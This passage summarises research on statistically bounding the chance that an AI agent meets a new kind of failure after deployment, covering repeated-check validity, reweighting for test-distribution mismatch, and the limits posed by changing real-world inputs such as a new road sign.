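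*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind Good–Turing to AI agents, using tasks from actual use, such as past user requests or work by beta testers. The method bounds the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. Developers can define "new" themselves, for example as any failure that their existing fixes wouldn't prevent.

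The bound remains valid however often the developers check it. An ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if a team keeps testing until the number looks good enough, because each check is another chance to be misled. With 20 independent checks, the chance that at least one bound is wrong would be 64%. On logs from real coding agents, the new method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound, whether or not the latter was corrected for repeated checks.

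Li, Hays and colleagues also extend the method to tests whose tasks have a different distribution from the tasks that occur in use. This should help when a test includes those tasks in the wrong proportions, but reweighting can't make up for tasks the test never includes.

Their guarantee also assumes that the distribution of tasks in use stays fixed. Jones and colleagues note the same limitation of beta tests, which can make test questions more realistic but can't account for changes over time. When the road authority introduces its temporary sign, the company's earlier logs won't include it. New logs would correct this fairly quickly. If the sign makes up one in 100,000 of those the fleet reads, the next ten million readings will include about 100 images of it, though someone still has to notice that the reader is misreading them.
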